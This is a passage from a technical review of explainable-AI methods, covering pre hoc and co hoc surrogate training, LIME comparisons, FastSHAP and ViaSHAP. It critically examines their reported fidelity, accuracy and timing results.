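| Dataset | Linear model alone | Ordinary network, surrogate fitted afterwards | Joint training, $\alpha = 0.8$ | Joint training, $\alpha = 0.1$ |
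|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian house prices | 0.410 | 0.237 (0.199) | 0.221 (0.100) | 0.403 (0.0006) |
| Car fuel use | 0.176 | 0.098 (0.093) | 0.096 (0.055) | 0.153 (0.001) |
| Red wine | 0.598 | 0.541 (0.034) | 0.540 (0.056) | 0.569 (0.001) |
| Census income | 0.824 | 0.850 (0.033) | 0.849 (0.021) | 0.836 (0.001) |
| Titanic survival | 0.774 | 0.785 (0.048) | 0.780 (0.026) | 0.764 (0.001) |

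With the weak penalty, joint training cut the fidelity error by 36% to 50% on four of the five datasets and barely affected predictive performance. Joint training can therefore achieve better fidelity than fitting a surrogate afterwards. On the wine data, the weak penalty increased the fidelity error, but setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 cut it by more than half without making predictions worse.

On the census data, the linear model's $R^2$ also rose, from 0.57 with the surrogate fitted after training to 0.72 at $\alpha = 0.8$ and 0.97 at $\alpha = 0.1$, so flatter outputs can't be the whole explanation.

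Joint training also made the networks easier for LIME to explain. LIME's neighbourhood error was lower for the jointly trained network than for the ordinary one in 38 of 45 combinations of dataset and $\alpha$. The explainer was the same in each comparison, so the change must come from the network. However, these figures come from single runs and vary erratically with $\alpha$.

On the house price data, the white box, a linear model, was too simple for the task. The ordinary network's squared error was 0.173 lower than the linear model's. With the strong penalty, the linear model explained the network almost perfectly, but the network's advantage shrank to 0.007. A linear model can't represent the curves and interactions that made the ordinary network more accurate, so the penalized network could match it only by losing them.

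Acun and Nasraoui acknowledge that a highly nonlinear relationship in the data could make their white box a poor guide. A linear explainer may also oversimplify a deep network, they note, which would limit the fidelity that training can achieve. Their experiments use only factorization machines, which are much closer to logistic regression than deep networks are.

### Predicting when a robot will drop an object

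*Enhancing Robotic Grasp Failure Prediction Using A Pre-hoc Explainability Framework* (Acun, Ashary and colleagues, 2024) applies pre hoc training to a simulated three-fingered robot hand. The hand grips a ball and shakes it, and the predictor uses each joint's position, velocity and effort to predict whether the grip is stable. The dataset has about 54,000 examples.

| | AUC | Share of the lead kept | Fidelity |
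|---|---|---|---|
| White box alone | 0.8080 | – | – |
| Ordinary black box | 0.8340 | 100% | 0.7532 |
| Pre hoc, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.8327 | 95% | 0.7860 |
| Pre hoc, $\lambda = 0.05$ | 0.8242 | 62% | 0.8718 |
| Pre hoc, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.8120 | 15% | 0.9560 |

The black box's lead was larger here than on the films or the credit data, and raising fidelity removed more of it. Acun and colleagues recommend a weight of 0.05 as a good balance, but that weight removes over a third of the lead. The simulation has no sensor noise or mechanical wear, so the results may not carry over to a real hand.

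The explanation is a ranking of features by importance. In work on credit and films, Acun and Nasraoui measure importance by multiplying each white-box coefficient by the feature's mean absolute deviation, which is its average distance from its mean. A feature with a large coefficient therefore ranks low if it hardly varies.

Even such a simple explanation is easy to misread. For the robot hand, the most important feature was the effort at the second joint of the third finger. Acun and colleagues code a stable grip as 1 and report that this feature raises the model's score, which would mean that more effort makes the grip more stable. Yet they conclude that it contributes to failure. Acun and Nasraoui's discussion of HELOC contains a similar contradiction. They report that a longer time since the last credit inquiry raises the predicted probability, but then associate recent inquiries with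 a higher probability.

### The case for using the white box alone

Rudin argues that people should use a white box instead of explaining a black one, and Acun and Nasraoui's own results support this. The white box's AUC was only 0.013 below the ordinary black box's on MovieLens 100k, 0.020 below on MovieLens 1M and 0.009 below on HELOC.

A lender using the HELOC data could make decisions with either the co hoc predictor or the white box. In 1,000 pairs of applicants where one repaid on time and the other did not, the predictor would rank about 13 more pairs correctly than the white box. In 1,000 pairs where the predictor accepts one applicant and refuses the other, the white box would misorder about 143, even though it is supposed to explain the predictor's decisions. If the lender used the white box to make the decisions, its explanations would be exact.

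Acun and Nasraoui reply that white boxes may be less accurate on complex datasets, and that switching a deployed system to a white box means training a new model from scratch, which takes time and resources. But pre hoc and co hoc training also produce a new predictor, so they require retraining too. A lender that has to retrain anyway could usually train a logistic regression faster than two models.

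Acun and Nasraoui also report that co hoc training makes the white box up to 3% more accurate, and they recommend it for fields where the law or the stakes require an interpretable model. This is plausible, because the predictor's probabilities can contain more information than yes-or-no labels. But their results tables don't include the white box's accuracy after co hoc training. A 3% rise in its AUC on any of these three datasets would put it above every black box they trained on the same data. That would be a reason to use co hoc training to build a better white box and then discard the black box.

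The reply about accuracy is more convincing for tasks where a white box is clearly worse, such as predicting house prices. But on these tasks a strong penalty removes most of the black box's advantage. A weak penalty is more promising. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the jointly trained network had about half the linear model's prediction error, and its explainer had half the fidelity error of a surrogate fitted afterwards. The linear explanation was still far from exact. Its fidelity error was 0.100, nearly half the network's prediction error of 0.221.

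## Pre hoc and co hoc training tested against LIME

The white box in pre hoc or co hoc training has one set of coefficients, so unlike LIME, it gives every applicant the same ranking of reasons. Acun and Nasraoui added a step that adapts the white box to the input being explained, so that it can also give individual explanations. They then compared the adapted white box with LIME on local fidelity, fidelity variation and time.

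### How the local explanations are made

The method has two phases. In the first, the developer trains the predictor $f$ and the white box $g$ much as before, but the disagreement penalty now runs over each training input's ten nearest neighbours:

$$\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{x_j \in N_{10}(x_i)} D\bigl(f(x_j), g(x_j)\bigr)$$

This penalty is less local than it looks. There is still only one white box, so the disagreement at $x_j$ is the same number in every neighbourhood that contains $x_j$. If $c_j$ is the number of those neighbourhoods, the double sum becomes

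$$\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j\, D\bigl(f(x_j), g(x_j)\bigr)$$

That is the global penalty with a weight on each training input. Typical applicants, who are close to many others, get the most weight, while an unusual applicant who is not among anyone's ten nearest neighbours gets none. The weights average ten, so if a developer implements the sum as printed, a given $\lambda$ acts about ten times as strongly as in the global version.

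The second phase makes the explanation local. It starts when someone asks for an explanation of an input $x$:

1. Find the training inputs nearest to $x$. The stated setting is 100 of them.
2. Look up the predictor's outputs for those neighbours.
3. Make a copy of the global white box.
4. Adjust the copy's coefficients by gradient descent, so that its outputs move closer to the predictor's on the neighbours.
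5. Multiply each adjusted coefficient by the feature's mean absolute deviation and report the results as importance scores.

In the lending example, the predicted risk rose from 0.20 with one missed payment to 0.56 with two, but only to 0.60 with three. A global white-box model has to average over both increases. For an applicant whose neighbours mostly have one or two missed payments, fine-tuning would raise the coefficient for missed payments.

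Acun and Nasraoui show one such change on HELOC, the dataset of home-equity credit applications. The most important feature globally was the applicant's worst recent delinquency. For one test applicant, the most important feature was the time since the last credit inquiry, and the share of instalment loans also mattered more than it did globally. The mean absolute deviations are the same for every applicant, so the change in ranking must come from the adjusted coefficients.

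The paper lists as one advantage that its frameworks "do not rely on random input perturbation and post-secondary model learning". The first part is true, because the neighbours are real records. The second part is not true of the local version, which fits a separate model for each input after training, as post-hoc methods do. The paper's discussion section calls this second phase "post-hoc fine-tuning".

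The second phase does not require a penalised predictor. A lender could train an ordinary predictor, fit a logistic regression to the same data and fine-tune that regression on each applicant's neighbours. Any advantage this version had over LIME would come from the explainer, so training for explainability deserves credit only for improvements beyond that.

### Results on credit applications

On HELOC, Acun and Nasraoui set the regularisation weight to 0.25 and scored ten neighbours per input. Both kinds of fidelity are label agreement, so higher is better, while lower is better for fidelity variation:

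| | Point fidelity | Neighbourhood fidelity | Fidelity variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.608 | 0.660 | 0.215 |
| Pre hoc | 0.827 | 0.959 | 0.062 |
| Co hoc | 0.830 | 0.965 | 0.050 |

Pre hoc and co hoc training perform almost equally well, and both perform much better than LIME. Fidelity variation adds little to the other columns because it depends only on the fidelity scores.

The fine-tuned white box matched the predictor on 96% of the neighbours but on only 83% of the inputs at the centre, although a local surrogate should normally do best at the centre. The likely reason is that fitting and scoring used largely the same neighbours. The second phase adjusts the white box to agree with the predictor on inputs near $x$, and neighbourhood fidelity then measures agreement on the inputs nearest to $x$. HELOC has 23 features, so the white box has 24 coefficients to fit to 100 neighbours.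 If the fine-tuning used only ten neighbours, as the table's label might suggest, the white box could match almost any pattern of labels.

The input $x$ is not among its training neighbours, so point fidelity is closer to a held-out test. By that measure, the explainer and predictor disagreed on 17% of applicants, down from 39% with LIME. About one applicant in six would still get an explanation from a model that gives the opposite decision to the predictor's. A lender could at least detect these cases by comparing the two labels before sending the explanation.

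LIME's point fidelity on HELOC was only 0.608, which is surprisingly low. The dataset's two classes are nearly equal in size, so an explainer that always gave the same label would probably score about 0.5. In Koriche and colleagues' tests, the label from LIME's surrogate differed from the predictor's in only 9% of classification tasks, compared with 39% here. The datasets and predictors differ, and part of the gap could come from HELOC itself. A predictor with an AUC of 0.77 may give many applicants a probability near 0.5, where a small error in the surrogate flips the label. LIME's settings could also be responsible. Acun and Nasraoui don't report the number of samples, the kernel width or the number of features LIME could use, and each of these can change its fidelity considerably.

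The choice of neighbours also favours their method. The fine-tuned white box learns from real records and is tested on real records, whereas LIME learns from synthetic samples but must predict the labels of real records. A neutral test would score both explainers on nearby records that neither had used for fitting.

Another missing baseline is the global white box without fine-tuning. If that white box already agreed with the penalised predictor on 83% of applicants, the second phase would not improve point fidelity, and every applicant could receive the same coefficients.

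### How much of the gain comes from the training

The best evidence on this comes from MovieLens 100k, the smaller of the two film datasets, because Acun and Nasraoui also ran their explainer there without the explainability penalty. LIME's neighbourhood fidelity was 0.741. The fine-tuned white box reached 0.805 on a predictor trained without the penalty. With pre hoc training, it reached either 0.960 or 0.990, as the paper reports different figures in different places.

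| Neighbourhood fidelity | LIME | Fine-tuned white box |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictor | 0.741 | 0.805 |
| Pre hoc predictor | – | 0.960 or 0.990 |

Replacing LIME therefore accounts for 0.064 of the gain, or between 26% and 29% of it, and the penalty accounts for the other 0.155 to 0.185. This split assumes that LIME explained the ordinary predictor, which the paper doesn't specify. The comparison also lacks a score for LIME on the pre hoc predictor. Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos found that joint training usually made their networks easier for LIME to explain, so that score might well have been above 0.741. The new explainer's advantage over LIME could then be larger or smaller on the pre hoc predictor than on the ordinary one.

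These scores also need to be compared with that of an explainer that labels every film "liked". Of the 100,000 ratings in the dataset, 82,520 meet the three-star threshold for that label. If the predictor used the label as often as it occurs in the data, this constant explainer would score 0.825, higher than both LIME and the fine-tuned white box without a penalty. Its actual score is probably higher, because a model with an AUC of 0.78 would rarely predict a probability below 0.5 when more than four fifths of the ratings are positive.

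The last column below converts neighbourhood fidelity into a skill score, taking 0.825 as the constant's score:

| | Point fidelity | Neighbourhood fidelity | Fidelity variation | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | – | 0.741 | – | −0.48 |
| No penalty | 0.818 | 0.805 | 0.352 | −0.11 |
| $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| $\lambda = 0.05$ | 0.878 | 0.892 | 0.113 | 0.38 |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.937 | 0.935 | 0.082 | 0.63 |
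| $\lambda = 0.25$ | 0.974 | 0.990 | 0.019 | 0.94 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.982 | 0.995 | 0.008 | 0.97 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.008 | 0.97 |

On this reading, the new explainer was worse than a constant until the penalty was added, so nearly all the useful improvement came from the training. But the constant's score may not stay at 0.825 as the penalty grows. If the penalty raises the predictor's few low probabilities above 0.5, nearly every film gets the label "liked", and agreement rises for any explainer, including the constant. Ruling this out would require the share of films that each predictor labels "liked", which the results omit.

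In the local experiments, raising the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.25 cut disagreement on the explained inputs from 15.3% to 2.6%. This drop is somewhat suspicious because in Acun and Nasraoui's earlier experiments with the global penalty, the same change on the same dataset increased global fidelity, measured by AUC, only from 0.821 to 0.843. The neighbourhood penalty may be stronger because it adds up ten neighbours, or the fine-tuning may work better on a penalised predictor. Label agreement may also have risen because one label became almost universal, which wouldn't affect an AUC in the same way.

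If the penalty was effectively ten times stronger, a weight of 0.25 would correspond to a global weight of 2.5, well beyond the highest value tested. Acun and Nasraoui found that, at a global weight of 1, the pre hoc predictor on MovieLens 100k kept 66% of the ordinary black box's lead over the white box. They report no accuracy figures for predictors trained with the neighbourhood penalty, so the table above shows how much the penalty improves fidelity on this dataset, but not how it affects accuracy.

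HELOC has no results without a penalty, so the gain there can't be split in the same way. The earlier global results suggest that the explainer may have contributed more on this dataset. At a weight of 0.25, Acun and Nasraoui measured a global fidelity of 0.766 for the pre hoc predictor, slightly below the ordinary black box's 0.773. A penalty of that strength evidently brought the two models' rankings no closer than ordinary training did. Again, this comparison holds only if the neighbourhood penalty isn't much stronger than the global one.

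### Neighbourhood size

Acun and Nasraoui also varied the number of neighbours for the pre hoc method on HELOC:

| Neighbours | Neighbourhood fidelity | Fidelity variation | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.883 | 0.2152 | 0.0121 |
| 10 | 0.935 | 0.0505 | 0.0127 |
| 100 | 0.967 | 0.0015 | 0.0144 |

They conclude that larger neighbourhoods give more stable and more faithful explanations. Variation in fidelity tends to fall automatically as neighbourhoods grow. The rise in fidelity is harder to dismiss, because a white box fitted to three records has little data to learn from, and more neighbours may well improve the fit.

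However, the last row is hard to reconcile with local explanations. With 100 neighbours, an input's score moves in steps of 0.01, so two inputs either tie or differ by at least 0.01. If the average jump between successive test inputs is 0.0015, at least 85% of the pairs of successive inputs must have tied. Separate models fitted to separate neighbourhoods would be unlikely to tie that often.

The test may have drawn its neighbours from too small a pool. The paper describes the neighbours as training instances, but a follow-up by the same group, *Optimizing Local Explainability in Robotic Grasp Failure Prediction*, describes them as test instances. The timing experiment on HELOC used 100 test inputs. If the neighbours came from those same 100 inputs, setting $k$ to 100 made every neighbourhood identical, and every applicant got practically the same explanation. Fidelity variation would then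 be close to zero regardless of the explanations' quality.

If the neighbours were test instances, an applicant's explanation would also depend on who else was in the batch, and a lender with only one application would have no neighbours to use.

For the film ratings, it isn't obvious what counts as a neighbour. Factorization machines usually receive a code for the user and a code for the film, each with a 1 in the matching column and 0 elsewhere. If that was the input here, two ratings that share a user or a film are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, and all other pairs are 2 apart. The average user in MovieLens 100k has about 100 ratings, so the "ten nearest" would be an arbitrary choice among a hundred or more ties.

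### Time

The clearest advantage over LIME is speed. In the earlier break-even calculation for HELOC, pre hoc makes up its 5.10 seconds of extra training by the 14th explanation. Using the slightly slower time for 100 neighbours doesn't change that number. Co hoc takes 5.40 seconds of extra training and 0.0135 seconds per explanation, so it needs 15 explanations.

The overall speed-up depends on how many explanations the lender needs:

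| Explanations | LIME (seconds) | Pre hoc with extra training (seconds) | LIME's time divided by pre hoc's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 5.11 | 0.07 |
| 14 | 5.34 | 5.26 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 38.1 | 6.20 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 381 | 16.1 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 3,812 | 115 | 33 |

Acun and Nasraoui write that their frameworks are "over 20 times faster" than LIME for 100 explanations, but their totals show a speedup of about 6 times. The speedup passes 20 times only after about 630 explanations and can never exceed 35 times, because LIME takes 0.381 seconds per explanation and pre hoc takes 0.011.

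Including the search over five regularisation weights would raise the extra training time to at least 25.5 seconds and the break-even count to 69. If LIME had needed only a fifth of its samples and a fifth of the time, the break-even count for a single training run would be 79. Even with both adjustments, a lender with thousands of applicants would recover the time quickly.

But very little of this time saving comes from the penalty. The second phase is fast because it starts from a finished white box, uses about 100 neighbours and can reuse stored outputs for the training data, while LIME has to make new predictor queries for every explanation. Fine-tuning a white box for an ordinary predictor should be just as fast per explanation, and the only extra training would be one logistic regression. The lender would have to keep the training records available, whereas LIME can work from summary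 statistics for each feature.

### Figures that need checking

Several numbers in the paper conflict with one another, and anyone who relies on the exact values should check them against the code or raw results:

- LIME's fidelity variation on HELOC is 0.2152 ± 0.0175. The same figures appear for pre hoc with three neighbours, and so does the ± 0.1939 on LIME's neighbourhood fidelity.
- Pre hoc with ten neighbours and a weight of 0.25 has a neighbourhood fidelity of 0.9587 on HELOC in the comparison with LIME, but 0.9350 in the table on neighbourhood size. Its fidelity variation is 0.0623 in one and 0.0505 in the other.
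- On MovieLens 100k, the text gives pre hoc a neighbourhood fidelity of 0.9597, which doesn't match any weight in the table. At a weight of 0.25, the table has 0.9903.
- The text gives co hoc a neighbourhood fidelity of 0.9647 on both HELOC and MovieLens 100k.
- In the row without a penalty, the figure 0.3524 appears both as the fidelity variation and as the ± on point fidelity.

A statistical check helps with the first and last of these. The ± figures on neighbourhood fidelity are mostly too large to be differences between repeated runs, so they are probably standard deviations across test inputs. For any set of scores in random order, the expected jump from one to the next satisfies

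$$\mathbb{E}\,\lvert s_{i+1} - s_i \rvert \;\le\; \frac{2}{\sqrt{3}}\,\sigma \approx 1.155\,\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Without a penalty, $\sigma$ is 0.1268, so the fidelity variation should be at most about 0.146, and 0.3524 can't be right. The paper reports that even the weakest penalty cut the variation by 63%, from 0.3524 to 0.1290. If the true starting point was 0.146 or less, the cut was at most 12%.

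The duplicated figures on HELOC probably belong to LIME. With three neighbours, a score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If such scores had a mean of 0.8833 and a standard deviation of 0.1939, their expected jump would be at most about 0.17, well below the reported 0.2152. For LIME, the limit is 1.155 times 0.1939, or 0.224, so 0.2152 is possible. The row for three neighbours therefore needs correcting, but the comparison between LIME and the new methods may be unaffected.

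The published algorithm for the second phase also contains an error. A loop that should collect the predictor's outputs for the neighbours calls the global white box instead, and the predictor never appears. If a programmer used those outputs as the target, the copy of the white box being trained would already match them perfectly. The gradient would be zero, so the coefficients would never change and every applicant would receive the global explanation. The loss function in the text does include the predictor, so the experiments may have used the correct version.

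### Untested cases

The global experiments cover three datasets, but the comparison with LIME covers two, and only one has a full set of scores. Both are binary classification tasks on tabular data, and the predictor is always a factorization machine. Acun and Nasraoui list images, text, regression and multiclass classification as future work. A deep network is harder for a logistic regression to approximate, so fine-tuning on neighbours might matter much more there, or the linear white box might fail to fit even a small neighbourhood.

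The robot-hand follow-up, *Optimizing Local Explainability in Robotic Grasp Failure Prediction*, is the only other test of the two-phase method against LIME. It reports that the method did better than LIME on point fidelity, neighbourhood fidelity and fidelity variation, took less time, and matched the black box's accuracy. The study extends the result to sensor data, but it comes from the same group, and there seems to be no independent replication.

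Neither comparison includes SHAP or a repaired version of LIME. A full SHAP explanation has perfect point fidelity by construction, so only a comparison of neighbourhood fidelity would be informative. Among the repaired versions, *ABLE* would be an especially strong baseline on these measures, because it approximates the decision boundary, and label agreement depends only on which side of that boundary an input falls.

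## FastSHAP and ViaSHAP: fast explanations learned after training or during it

Most of pre hoc training's speed advantage over LIME comes from its explainer rather than from the penalty on the predictor. FastSHAP provides fast explanations without changing the predictor, by training a neural network to explain a finished predictor in a single pass. ViaSHAP builds the same kind of explanation into the predictor itself. Both methods output approximate Shapley values, so comparing them helps show what a developer gains by training for explanations from the start.

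### Shapley values for three features

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To explain a prediction, one divides the gap between that prediction and a baseline among the features. Suppose the lender's predictor uses debt, missed payments and income, and gives one applicant these risks when only some of the features are known:

| Known features | Predicted risk, $v$ |
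|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Debt | 0.30 |
| Missed payments | 0.34 |
| Income | 0.20 |
| Debt and missed payments | 0.56 |
| Debt and income | 0.32 |
| Missed payments and income | 0.36 |
| All three | 0.60 |

SHAP's average over every order of the features, written as a sum over subsets, gives the Shapley value of feature $i$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

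$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $S$ is the set already known. For debt, this gives

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.30-0.20) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.56-0.34) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.32-0.20) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.60-0.36) = 0.17$$

Missed payments get 0.21 and income gets 0.02, so the three values add up to 0.40, the gap between 0.60 and 0.20. Debt alone adds 0.10 and missed payments alone add 0.14, but together they add 0.36. Shapley values split the extra 0.12 equally between the two.

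The formula uses every subset of the features, and $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets, so 20 features have about a million. *midr* (2025) points out that all the evaluations must be repeated for each new observation. Decision trees are an exception because TreeExplainer, described in *ContextualSHAP* (2025), uses a tree's structure to compute exact values in polynomial time.

For other models, Kernel SHAP samples some of the subsets and fits a regression to them, so its answer varies from run to run. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) measured this on restaurant reviews in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*. With 200 samples, Kernel SHAP took 3.5 seconds per review, and its word rankings from different runs had a correlation of only 0.16. With 8,000 samples, the correlation rose to 0.63, but each review took 123 seconds.

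### FastSHAP: an explainer trained afterwards

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, replaced the separate regression for each input with one network that learns to output all $d$ contributions. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a training input $x$ and a random subset $S$ of its features.
2. Find the predictor's output when only the features in $S$ are known.
3. Add up the explainer's contributions for those features.
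4. Update the explainer to reduce the squared gap between that sum and the change in the output.

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,S}\Bigl[\bigl(v_x(S) - v_x(\varnothing) - \textstyle\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr], \qquad p(S) \propto \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

With these sampling probabilities, exact Shapley values minimise the loss among all contributions that add up to the full gap, so the explainer can learn them without any precomputed Shapley values. If its contributions don't add up to the gap, FastSHAP can divide the difference equally among the features. Most predictors can't accept missing features, so by default a second model learns to imitate the predictor on incomplete inputs.

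FastSHAP learns its explainer, but it is still a post-hoc method because it doesn't change the predictor. On three tabular datasets, Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 predictor queries per explanation to match FastSHAP's accuracy. A better sampling method needed 200 to 500.

Jethani and colleagues also timed the methods on two image datasets. Their figures give the following break-even counts:

| | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
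|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP: extra training (minutes) | 693.57 | 146.49 |
| FastSHAP: 1,000 explanations (minutes) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Kernel SHAP: 1,000 explanations (minutes) | 453.69 | 1,089.50 |
| Break-even count against Kernel SHAP | 1,529 | 135 |
| Break-even count against Grad-CAM | about 2 million | about 560,000 |

Grad-CAM is already fast because it uses the network's gradients, so training FastSHAP is worthwhile only if its explanations are better. They were better in one test on CIFAR-10, where removing the image regions that FastSHAP ranked highest reduced accuracy more than removing those that Grad-CAM ranked highest.

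A learned explainer can take much longer to make up for its preparation time if it needs precomputed examples. Yang and colleagues trained theirs on reference values that took 184 seconds per review to compute, so 5,000 training examples take about 255 hours. The finished explainer needs less than 0.05 seconds per review. It saves time overall after about 270,000 explanations compared with Kernel SHAP using 200 samples, or after about 7,500 compared with Kernel SHAP using 8,000 samples. It gives the same answer on every run, but *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.61 between such an explainer's rankings and the reference values.

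### ViaSHAP: Shapley values inside the predictor

Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, introduced ViaSHAP, a network that outputs one contribution per feature and adds them up to make its prediction. As in a self-explaining network, point fidelity is perfect by construction, but many different sets of contributions could give the same sum. The training loss therefore combines the prediction error with FastSHAP's squared gap:

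$$\ell\bigl(y, f(x)\bigr) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\bigl(f(x^S) - f(\mathbf{0}) - \textstyle\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr], \qquad f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(x)$$

$x^S$ is the input with the features outside $S$ replaced by average values, and $\mathbf{0}$ is the input with every feature replaced. The regularisation weight $\beta$ was 10 in the main experiments.

FastSHAP can only improve the contributions, but ViaSHAP's loss can also change the predictor. In the lending example, the mean squared gap is 0.0034 even with exact Shapley values, because debt and missed payments interact. FastSHAP can't reduce this gap further without breaking the rule that the contributions add up. ViaSHAP can reduce it by weakening the interaction, much as ExpO makes a network closer to linear. Alkhatib and colleagues do not measure how much ViaSHAP weakens interactions.

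Earlier networks obtained exact Shapley values by restricting the architecture. In *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023), each internal unit represents one interaction among features and switches off if any of those features is missing. Dividing each unit's effect equally among its features gives the exact values in one pass. ViaSHAP gives up the guarantee of exact values to work with more ordinary networks.

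### How well ViaSHAP predicts

Alkhatib and colleagues tested ViaSHAP on 25 tabular datasets without tuning any of the models. The best version used a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. It had the best average rank by AUC, but its lead over XGBoost and random forests was not statistically significant. Versions that used a small standard network did worse than every competitor.

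The AUCs on four of the datasets show how much the results varied:

| Dataset | XGBoost | Random forest | Same network, no Shapley penalty | ViaSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.973 | 0.970 | 0.924 | 0.930 |
| Census income | 0.928 | 0.913 | 0.917 | 0.914 |
| HELOC | 0.767 | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.788 |
| PC2 | 0.646 | 0.631 | 0.458 | 0.827 |

On 15 datasets, ViaSHAP had a higher AUC than the same network trained without the penalty, and on six it had a lower one. The median difference was only 0.001, so the penalty reduced accuracy little, if at all. The gain was large on PC2, but there the network trained without the penalty did worse than chance. The comparison did not include logistic regression, so the results do not show where a white-box model would have been enough.

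### Learning during training or after it

To check the explanations, Alkhatib and colleagues ran a version of Kernel SHAP on each ViaSHAP model until its values converged. They also trained FastSHAP to explain the same models. The scores below are $R^2$ against the converged values:

| Dataset (features) | ViaSHAP | FastSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity (8) | 0.993 | 0.914 |
| HELOC (22) | 0.894 | 0.824 |
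| Satellite (36) | 0.873 | 0.126 |
| Jannis (54) | 0.722 | 0.776 |
| Indian Pines (220) | 0.333 | −0.615 |

ViaSHAP scored higher on 21 of the 25 datasets. Its $R^2$ was above 0.85 on 21 of the 25, and the four exceptions all had at least 27 features and at least four classes.

These scores come from a version without the final function that turns the summed contributions into probabilities, whereas the comparison with XGBoost used a version that included it. Removing the function made the explanations more accurate overall but lowered the AUC on 14 datasets, including from 0.827 to 0.659 on PC2. On HELOC, removing it improved both the explanations and the AUC.

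Both explainers worked on the same predictor, so the comparison isolates the explainer. But that predictor was trained to agree with its own contributions, and FastSHAP ran on default settings. If those settings included FastSHAP's usual treatment of missing features, FastSHAP was estimating slightly different values from the reference. A lender's real alternative would be FastSHAP on an ordinary network, which the experiments did not test.

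*Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) offers some independent support. In 37 of 40 comparisons, a model that produced both predictions and explanations matched the reference explanations better than a separately trained explainer did. The separate explainer also added 87.8 million parameters.

Neither the FastSHAP nor the ViaSHAP experiments included LIME. The baseline closest to LIME is Kernel SHAP, which took 57 seconds to explain 1,000 census predictions, compared with 0.0026 seconds for ViaSHAP. On Indian Pines, Kernel SHAP took 12 hours and ViaSHAP took 0.0023 seconds, but ViaSHAP's explanations were poor.

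The penalty made training on the census data about four times slower. It added a second to each pass over the 44,000 training records, about as long as Kernel SHAP takes to produce 17 explanations. If training takes 100 passes, ViaSHAP takes less total time than Kernel SHAP after about 1,700 explanations.

Alkhatib and colleagues did not time FastSHAP, but it too needs only one pass per explanation, plus another through the predictor. Most of the speed therefore comes from learning the explainer in advance, which can be done after the predictor is trained. The benefit of learning it during training, if it holds up, is greater accuracy.

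Learning explanations after training also works with more kinds of model. ViaSHAP needs a model trained by gradient descent, which rules out ordinary tree ensembles. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) trained explainers for logistic regression and LightGBM that were fast enough for live fraud review and gave results close to Kernel SHAP's. They then studied 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, and found that the explanations made reviewers more confident but no more accurate.

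### When the training cost returns

A FastSHAP explainer is trained to explain one predictor, so it goes out of date when that predictor is retrained. At the speeds measured on CIFAR-10, a company that retrained every month would need more than 1,529 explanations a month for FastSHAP to save time over Kernel SHAP. ViaSHAP needs no separate update, but its penalty adds computation to every training run, whereas LIME adds none.

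A model trained once for many datasets could avoid much of this. Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, added ViaSHAP's loss to a network trained on 256,000 synthetic datasets. The network takes labelled examples as input to make predictions on a new dataset, so a lender could replace the examples without retraining. Across 14 datasets with few features, explaining 50 cases took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 610 seconds for Kernel SHAP.

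Sena and Azevedo's experiment also separates the architecture from the training:

| | AUC | $R^2$ against Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 0.848 | – |
| Contributions built in, no Shapley loss | 0.837 | 0.179 |
| Contributions built in, with Shapley loss | 0.848 | 0.963 |

In ViaSHAP, contributions that were only required to add up to the prediction approximated Shapley values poorly. Training with the Shapley loss made them accurate, and average AUC matched that of the version trained without it.

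*ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) goes further by using a pretrained explainer that never queries the predictor. The explainer doesn't need retraining, but if two features are closely correlated, it can't determine which one a particular predictor uses.

### When the data shift

The data can also shift while the predictor stays the same. LIME and Kernel SHAP query the predictor anew for each explanation, but a learned explainer has to generalise to inputs unlike its training data. In a controlled test, *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that a fixed learned explainer became steadily less faithful as the shift grew. That explainer decomposed a small network's internal activations, so the result may not apply to FastSHAP. ViaSHAP's contributions would still add up to the prediction after a shift, but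 they might no longer be close to Shapley values.

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) tracked fidelity over time on card-fraud data. The model was an isolation forest, which flags transactions that random splits quickly separate from the rest. Ozechi trained it on the first 60% of the transactions and divided the remaining 40% into four consecutive windows of 59,054 each. In each window, 54% to 70% of the features had shifted, but Ozechi found no significant change in how the features related to fraud.

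An explainer called ExIFFI ranked the features by reading the forest's splits. To measure fidelity, Ozechi replaced the five highest-ranked features with their medians from the training period and recorded the relative change in the model's score. A larger change means higher fidelity:

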